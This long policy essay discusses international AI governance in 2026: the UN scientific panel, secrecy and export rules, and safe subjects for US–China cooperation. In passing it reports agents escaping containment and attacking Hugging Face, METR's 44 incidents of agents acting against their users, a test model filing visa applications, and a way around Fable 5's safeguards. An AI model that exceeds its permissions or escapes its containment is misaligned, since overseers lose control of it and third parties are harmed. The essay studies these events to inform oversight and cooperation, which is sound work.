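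Many countries find even public knowledge hard to use. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. It adds that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology. A reliable summary of last year's research would greatly help officials who now get their information from salespeople.

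The reply is convincing for jobs, schools and hospitals, but not for dangers that first appear in unreleased models. OpenAI's staff saw the first signs of trouble more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody else could have learned of them by reading. The panel observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. That is a good reason to collect reports internationally, but someone must first obtain them.

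An assessment panel can be well informed about unreleased models if other people have access to them and may publish what they find, though the panel can't create that access itself. In May 2026, METR used non-public information and internal models from four developers to document 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The UN panel can read METR's published findings without seeing the confidential material.

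### Members with ties to developers

The people who know most about frontier AI usually work for the companies that build it, have worked for them, or take money from their investors. A panel that excluded them all would have fewer conflicts of interest but be easier to fool. An engineer who has trained large models can often tell when a company's published explanation leaves out something important, even if she can't reveal what her own employer does.

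The UN chose to include people who work for AI companies. SITA reported that the nominees included Joëlle Barral, a research and engineering director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory, and both are on the final list. When it launched the preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described its members as "independent of any government, company or institution". That can only mean that they don't take instructions from their employers, since some of those employers have an interest in the results. For example, when the panel examined OpenAI's agents, a Google employee on the panel would have been judging a competitor.

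Before the General Assembly established the panel, an Oxford white paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), proposed that each working group include at most three experts with industry ties and that companies offer their knowledge through a separate advisory council. This would let the panel hear from developers without giving them many of its seats. The proposal wouldn't cover looser ties, such as those of a professor whose research institute depends on a donor with shares in an AI company.

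Looser connections caused the trouble in September 2026. Four days after the brief on the Hugging Face incident, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Ahmed wrote that the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. Tech Policy Press had raised a related complaint in July. The panel had named its own funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but it hadn't said how much they gave or published declarations of its members' interests.

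Ties through donors don't show that anyone distorted the panel's findings. The brief was unflattering to OpenAI, and a donor who had invested in the company would presumably have preferred a milder one. But a donor might also prefer warnings about loss of control to, say, research on wages, and that influence would show up in the choice of subjects rather than in any particular sentence. Readers can't judge whether this happened without knowing who has ties to whom.

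The climate panel faced the same problem and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy only in 2011, 23 years after it was founded, following an outside review of its procedures. The AI panel could move faster, since publishing its members' employers, shareholdings and sources of research money would take little effort and wouldn't reveal anything about how to build a model.

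## The case for keeping frontier research inside companies and countries

Many executives and officials would rather keep frontier research inside their own companies and countries. Some of them don't mind a panel that reads published papers, although the US government voted against the UN's panel. They object to showing outsiders anything unpublished, because the owner of a secret loses something by sharing it and can't get it back.

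### Why companies guard their methods

Training methods cost much more to find than to copy. Suppose a company spends $200 million trying 40 ways of teaching a model to write software, at $5 million each, and only one works. A rival that learns which one worked can repeat it for $5 million and skip the months spent on the other 39. If the rival then sells an equally good model for less, the company may never earn back its money, and its investors will be less willing to pay for the next 40 attempts.

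Secrecy is a more practical way to protect training methods than the patents a drug company would use. A developer has to publish a method to patent it, and then can't see whether rivals are copying it inside their own data centres.

Investors also pay more for a company that is ahead of its competitors. In mid-2026 they valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*, and they would presumably have valued it much lower if they had expected competitors to match its models within weeks. OpenAI had just proposed giving the US government a 5% stake, worth $42.6 billion at that valuation. If the government accepted, it would have its own financial reason to keep the company's methods private.

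### Why governments want secrecy too

An AI model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner repair it or a criminal exploit it. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026 after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. In such cases, it matters a great deal who gets the model first. If the owners of important software have it a month before anyone else, they can repair many of the flaws before criminals learn about them.

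Such a group has to be small because each added member raises the risk of a leak. If each member had a 1% chance of leaking something in a given year, independently of the others, a group of five would have about a 5% chance of at least one leak. For a group of 40, the size of the UN panel, the chance would be about 33%. Nobody knows how likely a scientist on an AI panel is to leak something.

Disclosure is also irreversible, so anyone who is unsure whether a method is dangerous has a reason to keep it secret for now and decide later whether to publish it. But if the secret includes a warning about a problem, waiting leaves other developers to discover that problem for themselves.

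Holders of frontier research also argue that a lead gives a careful developer time for safety work. If company A is six months ahead of company B, it can spend three months testing a new model and still release first. If leaks had reduced its lead to two months, the same tests would put it a month behind, and its managers might cut them short. Forethought wants its proposed international project to be far ahead of competitors for much the same reason.

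This argument holds only if the leader is careful and uses its extra time for safety. OpenAI was one of the leading developers when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and its staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. A leader could also spend a six-month lead making its next model more capable. So the argument is a good reason to protect a developer that has committed to using its lead for safety, but a weaker one for protecting leads in general.

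American officials apply similar reasoning to countries. In November 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to protect American AI technology from foreign states and criminal organisations, among others, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department creates task force to protect AI technologies*. An international panel with Chinese members would ask for the kind of information that the task force is supposed to protect.

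### What developers publish and what they keep

Developers have become more secretive as AI has become more valuable. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, had tightened its internal review of papers and was holding back "strategic" ones on generative AI for six months. A DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now.

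OpenAI had already become less open by 2023, when it left the size, training data and training method of GPT-4 out of its technical report, citing both competition and safety. In August 2025 it published the weights of two smaller models called gpt-oss, but not their training data. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish work on making AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It is more open about safety research, and in 2025 it released software that helps outsiders trace how a model arrives at an answer.

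In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI model, but it has not released the model or the method behind it. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians can confirm those results without trusting OpenAI. The company warned that the others could contain errors.

This compromise is attractive, and it works because readers can check a proof without seeing anything else. Safety research rarely produces results that can be checked this way. To check a developer's claim that its model doesn't deceive users, a reader needs the model, or at least detailed records of the tests.

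Anthropic's account of its own incidents that month is probably closer to what a safety panel could expect. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) describes a report in which the company confirmed several incidents without naming the affected systems. A State Department official supplied some of the missing detail, saying that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Staff processed none of them. Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving this out, but a panel with only the company's report would not have known which systems to ask about.

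### How Washington became a gatekeeper

Until the summer of 2026, American developers largely decided which outsiders saw their unreleased models. Within a few months, the US government had taken over part of that decision, mostly through requests to the developers.

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing, but developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with the government. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, reports that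 an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House postponed the signing over concerns that the earlier draft would hurt American competitiveness.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but also describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The order also makes "other trusted partners", which would presumably include a foreign testing institute, wait until the American government has finished.

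Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, with a binding order covering Fable 5, a general-use model the company had launched on 9 June, and the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

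Sy and Hudgins report in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that the alarm came from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who told White House officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Dozens of researchers and technology workers signed an open letter complaining that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. That is a serious objection to the security argument for secrecy, because the people repairing software lost the tool along with anyone who wanted to misuse it.

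Britain asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who saw "zero chance" of one. The newspaper also reports that American officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether while they assessed them, and hadn't set out to punish Britain or Europe. If that is right, they used an export rule to shut off the models for everyone, perhaps because no other law would have let them. The US government lifted the restrictions after weeks of negotiations, once Anthropic had agreed to additional guardrails.

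The White House asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, it was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

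In July the broadcaster CNBC reported that the government would also have to approve the lists of organisations that got early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models for cybersecurity. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that companies took part voluntarily. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* compares the two accounts and finds CNBC's more convincing. Unlike most critics, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, objected because he feared that such controls would make the United States lose the AI race. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released a model that matched or beat the best American ones on at least one independent test.

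The dispute then reached UK AISI, the foreign institute with the most experience of testing American models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their new models before the US government had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". The companies did not object, according to a Politico report cited by the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its new Mythos 5.1. But Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, so the White House's request may not have been the only reason.

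On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its position and that developers could again share unreleased models with UK AISI. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it, so the public evidence for the reversal is a newspaper report.

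The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump set up in October, has since declared that companies must fix security incidents involving their models and report them to the government. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*) but specified no penalties. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that the force is not a regulator and that no federal law requires such reports.

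Only the June directive clearly had legal force among the measures that restricted access, but the companies complied with the government's requests too. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence research institute, suggests that they did so because the directive showed the government could order what it had requested, and because no developer wants to lose the government as a customer. An international panel that wants access to an unreleased American model should therefore expect to need permission from both the developer and the US government, even where the law requires only the developer's.

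### When showing something to a foreigner is an export

American export law applies to conversations as well as shipments. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. Its *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports to include releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a deemed export. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release can be a spoken or written exchange, or an inspection that reveals the technology. An engineer in California who explains a controlled process with a foreign student in the room has therefore exported it.

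The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* explains that the export is treated as going to the student's home country. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States or to some protected people, such as refugees, and the regulations don't cover published work. The table applies these rules to an American engineer who meets members of an international panel, assuming that her company's unpublished training method counts as technology.

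| What she shares | With whom | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| A published paper | A Chinese citizen, anywhere | No |
| An unpublished training method, explained aloud | A German citizen, in Washington | Yes, to Germany |
| The same method | A Chinese citizen with US permanent residence, in Washington | No |
| The same method | A Brazilian citizen, in Geneva | Yes |
| A file of model weights | A laboratory in Toronto | Yes |
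| A model's answers to questions | A foreign citizen, in Washington | Probably not, unless they reveal controlled technology |

When an engineer explains something to panel members from Germany, Brazil and China, the explanation is an export to all three countries, and the engineer may say only what the strictest of the three sets of rules allows. Meeting in a neutral country or signing a confidentiality agreement doesn't change this, because the rules concern who receives the information, not whether they repeat it. The panel could ask some members to leave, but it would then lose much of the benefit of having members from different countries.

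However, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* says that an export needs a licence only where another part of the regulations requires one. Items not on the government's control list fall into a residual category called EAR99, and exporters can send most of these to most countries without a licence. Sanctions and restrictions on certain military users still apply.

In January 2025 BIS added an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, according to the same firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports the removal.

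By December 2026, the written rules were less of an obstacle to a mixed panel than the events of June might suggest. An American developer could probably show its weights to a British or German scientist without a licence, while a Chinese or Iranian member would need more careful legal advice. The November rule is stricter about computing power, requiring a licence to send advanced chips to several more countries, including Singapore, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested putting their joint laboratory in Singapore, where it would now need the US government's permission to buy American chips.

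Export regulations exclude fundamental research, which means work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as long as they haven't accepted restrictions on it for commercial or security reasons. A panel that publishes everything can rely on this exemption. But developers will share unpublished work only with people who promise not to publish it, and a panel whose members make that promise can no longer count on the exemption.

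The other difficulty is that officials can restrict access by letter, so a panel could comply with every published regulation and still lose its access in an afternoon. The June directive covered any access by foreigners, including someone in Paris typing questions into Fable 5, which is much broader than the ordinary rule on showing technology to foreign nationals. A panel would also need to know the citizenship of everyone who used a model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig gives companies similar advice in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

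The directive also shows how hard it is to keep frontier research inside one country. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to models their own company had built. American developers recruit researchers worldwide, so enforcing such a rule for long would slow the country's own leading companies.

### Who would check the work

The main criticism of keeping research inside companies and countries is that outsiders have to take important claims on trust. In June the government regarded Fable 5 as a security risk and Anthropic disagreed. According to Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter whom Sy interviewed, many security experts who had seen Amazon's findings thought the government had overreacted. Others couldn't judge because neither side had published the technique. If the government was right, publishing it would have helped attackers. A small group of trusted outsiders could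 have examined the evidence and reported a conclusion without revealing the details, but no such group had a recognised role.

RUSI makes a related complaint that, under the executive order, the government uses a classified threshold to choose which models to examine. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published law that sets out its powers.

Critics also argue that secrecy makes allies dependent. According to City AM, Narayan complained in June that the whole of Britain had lost the best AI available, and he called for more British AI. A group of companies including BAE Systems has since announced plans for a British frontier model. RUSI warns that other countries will turn to models with published weights, many of which are Chinese. Withholding American models may keep some capabilities from rivals, but it also gives those rivals new customers.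 RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

Defenders of secrecy can reasonably agree that claims about AI need checking but argue that a national testing body should do it. Such a body can hire people with security clearances and examine a model in a government building, and the government can prosecute anyone who leaks. Fewer people would learn the secrets than with an international panel, and none of them would answer to a foreign government.

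Britain is the best evidence for this view. UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, as did the US government and several private testers. In October the British government announced another £120 million for the institute. It is also setting up a separate laboratory for biological threats, and the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* lists promises of trusted model access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers evidently trust some public bodies with access to sensitive models.

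The American testing centre is in much worse shape. It belongs to the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Delo puts the centre's budget at $15 million, which would still be very little for a body meant to check some of the world's most valuable companies.

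China's government has extensive powers over technology companies, but Delo reports that it has no central body for AI safety and that several agencies share the work. Many of the country's best technical experts work at private research institutes, which can't require developers to show them their most advanced models.

American companies have also promised to pay for some checking. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that, after a December meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, the companies were due to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent committee to first meet by 31 January 2027. The auditors may be good, but the companies will choose and pay them.

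National bodies could therefore do much of the checking, but in December 2026 the country with the most frontier developers had one of the weaker bodies. Britain's institute was stronger, but it had lost access to a new American model that autumn after a request from a friendly government. National bodies also can't do much about distrust between rivals, which was one of the arguments for a joint laboratory.

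## The case for cooperating only on selected subjects

A government that keeps all its frontier research at home protects some subjects that hardly need protection. If an American scientist explains an unpublished training method to a Chinese scientist, her company loses something valuable. But if the two work out how an inspector could count the chips in a data centre without seeing what the chips are computing, neither learns how to build a better model. Both governments gain a tool they would need for almost any future agreement.

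Supporters of selective cooperation want a panel to work on subjects like chip counting and leave training methods to companies and national institutes. Such a panel would rarely need access to unreleased models, so developers would have few requests to refuse and rivals could join from the start. An assessment panel has the same advantages, but a selective panel could also do new research.

Scientists from rival countries already work together often. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

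### Four ways to lose by cooperating

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, is one of that paper's 22 authors. They describe four dangers in working with a rival on AI safety but don't claim the list is complete.

One danger is capability spillover, which could make AI more capable everywhere. Training on human ratings is an example. A model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with three more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. To correct this, a developer asks people which of two answers they prefer, trains a second model to predict their preferences, and adjusts the first model until its answers score well. The resulting model does what people ask, which makes it easier to control but also much easier to sell, and it's hard to see how anyone could have had the first benefit without the second.

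Spillover can also come from testing. Researchers found that models did much better on many tasks when given the four-word instruction "think step by step". Testers use this instruction to find out the most a model can do, and some developers have built it into their models' standing instructions. A tester who shares it with a rival also gives the rival a way to improve its own models.

Even a mathematical check can have this effect. In model checking, a program checks whether any state a system can reach breaks a given rule. This may reveal properties that the developers didn't know about. For example, if it showed that part of a system never affected the result, they could remove that part and run the system more cheaply. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) adds that safety researchers' attempts to understand how models work internally seem to have helped others build models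 that handle longer texts.

Another danger is that joint research helps a follower more than the leader. If two companies develop a testing method together that the leader had already discovered, only the follower saves time, and the lead shrinks. The lead stays the same if the method is new to both and saves them equal time. A leader therefore has more reason than a follower to worry about joint research, because it is more likely to know the results already.

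Cooperation can also expose secrets that have little to do with building AI. An inspector who visits a data centre to count its chips may notice which security systems protect the building. Finally, a partner might use cooperation to do harm, by planting a backdoor in shared software or by borrowing computing power for safety experiments and using it to train a model that breaks into computers.

### Which subjects are safer

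Bucknall and colleagues rate each of these four dangers in four areas of research. Verification methods are ways of checking claims about AI, such as how much computing power went into a training run. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting an accident. Infrastructure includes the computers and software that safety researchers use, and evaluations are tests of what models can do and how they behave. The table gives each rating and the main reason for it.

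| | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification methods** | Minimal: they confirm claims about a system and don't improve it | Minimal: partners can agree to check only properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: designing checks for chips may reveal how the chips work | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
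| **Protocols** | Minimal: partners write down what experts already know | Minimal: partners can stick to knowledge they share | Minimal: partners can leave out national security | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though countries sometimes bend standards in their own favour |
| **Infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate: the same tools can help build better models | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools for its own models, but partners might notice | Moderate: partners may have to describe their existing systems | Moderate: a partner could misuse computing power or tamper with software |
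| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate: drawing out a model's best performance can improve it slightly | Minimal to moderate: a rival could learn how to do this | Moderate: tests of hacking or weapons skills draw on sensitive knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint testers may get access to a model, though others would probably notice misuse |

Verification suits cooperation because the inspector only checks a specific claim. A verifier asks whether a developer used the dataset it says it used, whereas an evaluator who asks what data the developer used could learn almost anything from the answer. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly unarmed aircraft over their territory to take pictures. The treaty limited how sharp the pictures could be, so every government knew in advance how much the others would see.

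The main worry about cooperating on verification is that Chinese engineers who helped design a device to count computing operations might build in a hidden way to make it undercount. The remedy is to publish the design and pay outsiders to find flaws. Publishing a training method would be unthinkable, but publishing the design improves a device that both sides have to trust.

Much research also remains to be done. Researchers have used mathematical proofs to show that software meets its specification since the 1960s, but these methods don't yet work for language models or AI agents that interact with people. Methods for verifying how much computing power a country uses are also at an early stage, and they would have to withstand attempts to tamper with the hardware.

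Protocols are safer still, because partners could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on how well a company should protect its model weights, while each company kept its own security arrangements secret. But standards are political. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese companies got an international body to adopt technical standards that suited them, which foreign firms in China then had to follow. The researchers consider this an exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

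Evaluations cover both safe and dangerous subjects. Countries can compare how often models produce biased or false answers in Hindi and Portuguese without revealing much, and they need each other's speakers to do it well. Cooperating on a test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent is riskier, because someone who knows how to make one has to write the questions. Bucknall and colleagues say that cooperation on evaluations and shared infrastructure is harder, but they don't tell governments to avoid it.

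All these ratings are expert judgments. Nobody has measured how many months a rival gained from a joint test, and "minimal to moderate" doesn't correspond to any number. The reasons are mostly convincing, but another group of experts could easily rate some of the combinations differently. The paper also leaves the benefits of cooperation in each area to later research, so a government can't use the ratings to judge whether the safest subject is worth its scientists' time.

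### What rivals can talk about

Much of the contact between American and Chinese experts takes place in track II dialogues, which are unofficial meetings of private citizens such as professors and retired officials. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites a count of 12 such dialogues on AI between China and the West. Guest and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tried to work out what participants can safely discuss, a problem that the members of a panel also face.

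They distinguish two kinds of leak. A participant might reveal how to build a more dangerous system, or only how capable her country's systems already are. A government could have good reasons to prevent the second kind too, even though it sounds harmless. A rival who learns that the AI controlling a power grid is unreliable knows what to attack, and one who learns that a feared military system doesn't work may behave more boldly.

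It's less clear whether revealing capabilities makes countries race harder. Guest and Williams compare two mathematical models of technology races. In the older model, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous, while in the newer one this happens only if a small advantage in performance greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. Both models depend on strong assumptions. Governments also sometimes deliberately reveal their capabilities because this calms their rivals.

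Guest and Williams conclude that many subjects are fairly safe if participants stay away from unpublished details. The table gives some of their examples.

| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers' precautions** | Lessons from testing models before release | Details of a test that reveal a model's design or training data |
| **Regulation** | Whether a country needs one AI regulator or several | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
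| **Keeping AI from third parties** | When researchers should delay publishing a discovery | How a developer protects its model weights |
| **Catastrophic accidents** | Published experiments on models that deceive their users | New problems in unreleased models |

They also consider a few technical subjects fairly safe, such as spotting when a model behaves abnormally and preventing accidents between AI systems with different owners. In the "flash crash" of 2010, for example, trading programs reacted to each other and share prices collapsed within minutes. Neither the United States nor China could prevent such an accident alone if half the programs were in the other country.

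But even discussions of routine subjects can leak information. If a developer mentions that it has started testing whether its models can help design viruses, listeners may conclude that the models have become good at biology. If it suddenly doubles its security staff, they may conclude that it has built something worth stealing. Even a wrong guess can set off a race. Participants would have to watch what they imply as well as what they say, which would make conversation somewhat stilted. Guest and Williams accept that participants would often learn more from each other if they could mention unpublished work.

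### Nuclear locks and a joint explosion

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in this way even on nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, the Americans gave the Soviets the basic designs for permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. They did so out of self-interest, because locks on Soviet weapons would also protect American cities from an unauthorised attack.

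Drawing on Ding (2024), *Keep your enemies safer* (Bucknall et al.) adds that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. A Soviet engineer who understood the idea could design a lock for a Soviet warhead without any American seeing the weapon.

Ding argues that countries share some safety technologies and not others because complex ones are much harder to pass on. Much of the skill needed to use them is not in any manual, so engineers learn it partly by working beside people who already have it. To fit an advanced lock deep inside a warhead, for example, the engineers would have to discuss how the warhead works. Rivals can therefore share a complex safety technology only if their scientists trust each other enough to work closely together and their governments allow it.

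A rule that developers must disconnect an AI agent as soon as it reaches the internet without permission resembles an early lock, because a rival can adopt it after reading one page. A method for training a model not to deceive people is probably closer to an advanced lock. It may work only with certain data and a certain training order, and engineers adapting it to another company's model might need to see how that company trains.

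The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 went further than sharing a design. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure each other's explosions. The Americans wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and time how fast the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviets preferred to measure the tremors from far away. In August 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to measure an American explosion, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Both sides could then compare the methods on the same explosions, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

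In 1988, American and Soviet scientists worked at each other's secret nuclear test sites while their hosts kept the bomb designs secret. This is an encouraging precedent for letting Chinese and American inspectors into each other's data centres, but the scientists had a treaty to verify and only one quantity to measure, the explosive yield. AI has no such treaty, and the closest equivalent to yield is the computing power used in a training run, which becomes a poorer guide to a model's abilities each year as developers learn to do more with less. Cheating on nuclear tests would also have been hard to hide because a large explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, whereas a training run produces no seismic signal to detect.

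### What governments have tried

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and it went badly. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who were there, who said the Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". An article in China-US Focus also says that official talks about the risks of AI stall on sanctions and technology restrictions.

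That November the two presidents nevertheless agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in more talks until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals with its ability to break into computer systems.

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese write "AI". The Greek news site InfoCom points out that the White House didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents it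 would cover, or what each side would have to tell the other.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several experts on what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one government should warn the other when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo also said that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, which no American federal law does. Without that requirement, American officials might not know about incidents they should report to Beijing.

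In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that they were still developing the channel on 12 November.

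An incident channel belongs with protocols, the safest of the four areas, but testing belongs with evaluations. Bessent's officials will give away very little if they describe how to organise a test, but explaining how to draw out a model's best performance at hacking would share roughly what Bucknall and colleagues warn about. The risk of an incident report also depends on what it contains. "One of our agents may be in your hospital network" reveals little that the hospital won't soon discover, but its engineers will also want to know which flaw the agent used and how it avoided notice, which are more sensitive details. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how the two sides protect such information.

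Other governments have been more ambitious. On 21 September Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister launched a declaration that AI must remain under human control. enikos.gr's *AI* counts 22 signatory countries, The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) counts 21, and Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* counts 20 plus the European Union. The signatories want common standards, shared reports of serious safety incidents and perhaps a new international institution that would set standards, help with verification and bring governments together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. Stubb would like the institution to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency.

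Most of the signatories' proposals fit the selective approach, and they don't ask anyone to slow down or pause development. But they also want mandatory tests before release, run by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. Those tests would again involve developers' most sensitive work.

The signatories include Germany, Canada, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea didn't sign. Nearly all the frontier developers are in the countries that stayed out, so the signatories can agree on what an incident is but will mostly have to rely on others to report one. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, hopes that Britain will take up the subject when it chairs the G20 group of large economies.

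In October, about 400 scientists signed a letter calling for something narrower: standards for how developers keep AI agents inside the systems meant to contain them, and a registry of incidents. Neither protocol requires a developer to reveal how it trains its models.

### Whether the safe subjects are useful

Protocols get the lowest risk ratings largely because the partners tell each other nothing new, and a panel could earn the same rating by discussing nothing useful. The agreement on nuclear weapons illustrates the problem. Neither president gave anything up by promising to keep humans in charge, and the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* observes that they never defined what the promise meant in practice. An officer may formally make the decision while relying entirely on an AI system's warning. To exercise real control, he would have to know where the warning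 came from and have time to question it. Sullivan still valued the agreement because it showed that the two governments could agree on anything about AI.

Choosing subjects because both sides already favor them can have the same drawback. *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 policy documents from the two countries and found common ground on matters such as transparency and reliability. Talks about these would probably go smoothly, but two governments that both want reliable AI can still disagree about how to test for it.

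The attack on Hugging Face is a fairer test, because a panel should help prevent accidents of that kind. OpenAI's staff noticed forbidden internet access about 45 days before the attack. If developers had agreed on a containment standard that required them to stop a run after such a discovery until someone had explained it, the agents might never have reached Hugging Face. Other companies could have learned of the behaviour through a registry and checked their own systems for it. Scientists could write the rules for both the standard and the registry without learning anything about OpenAI's training methods.

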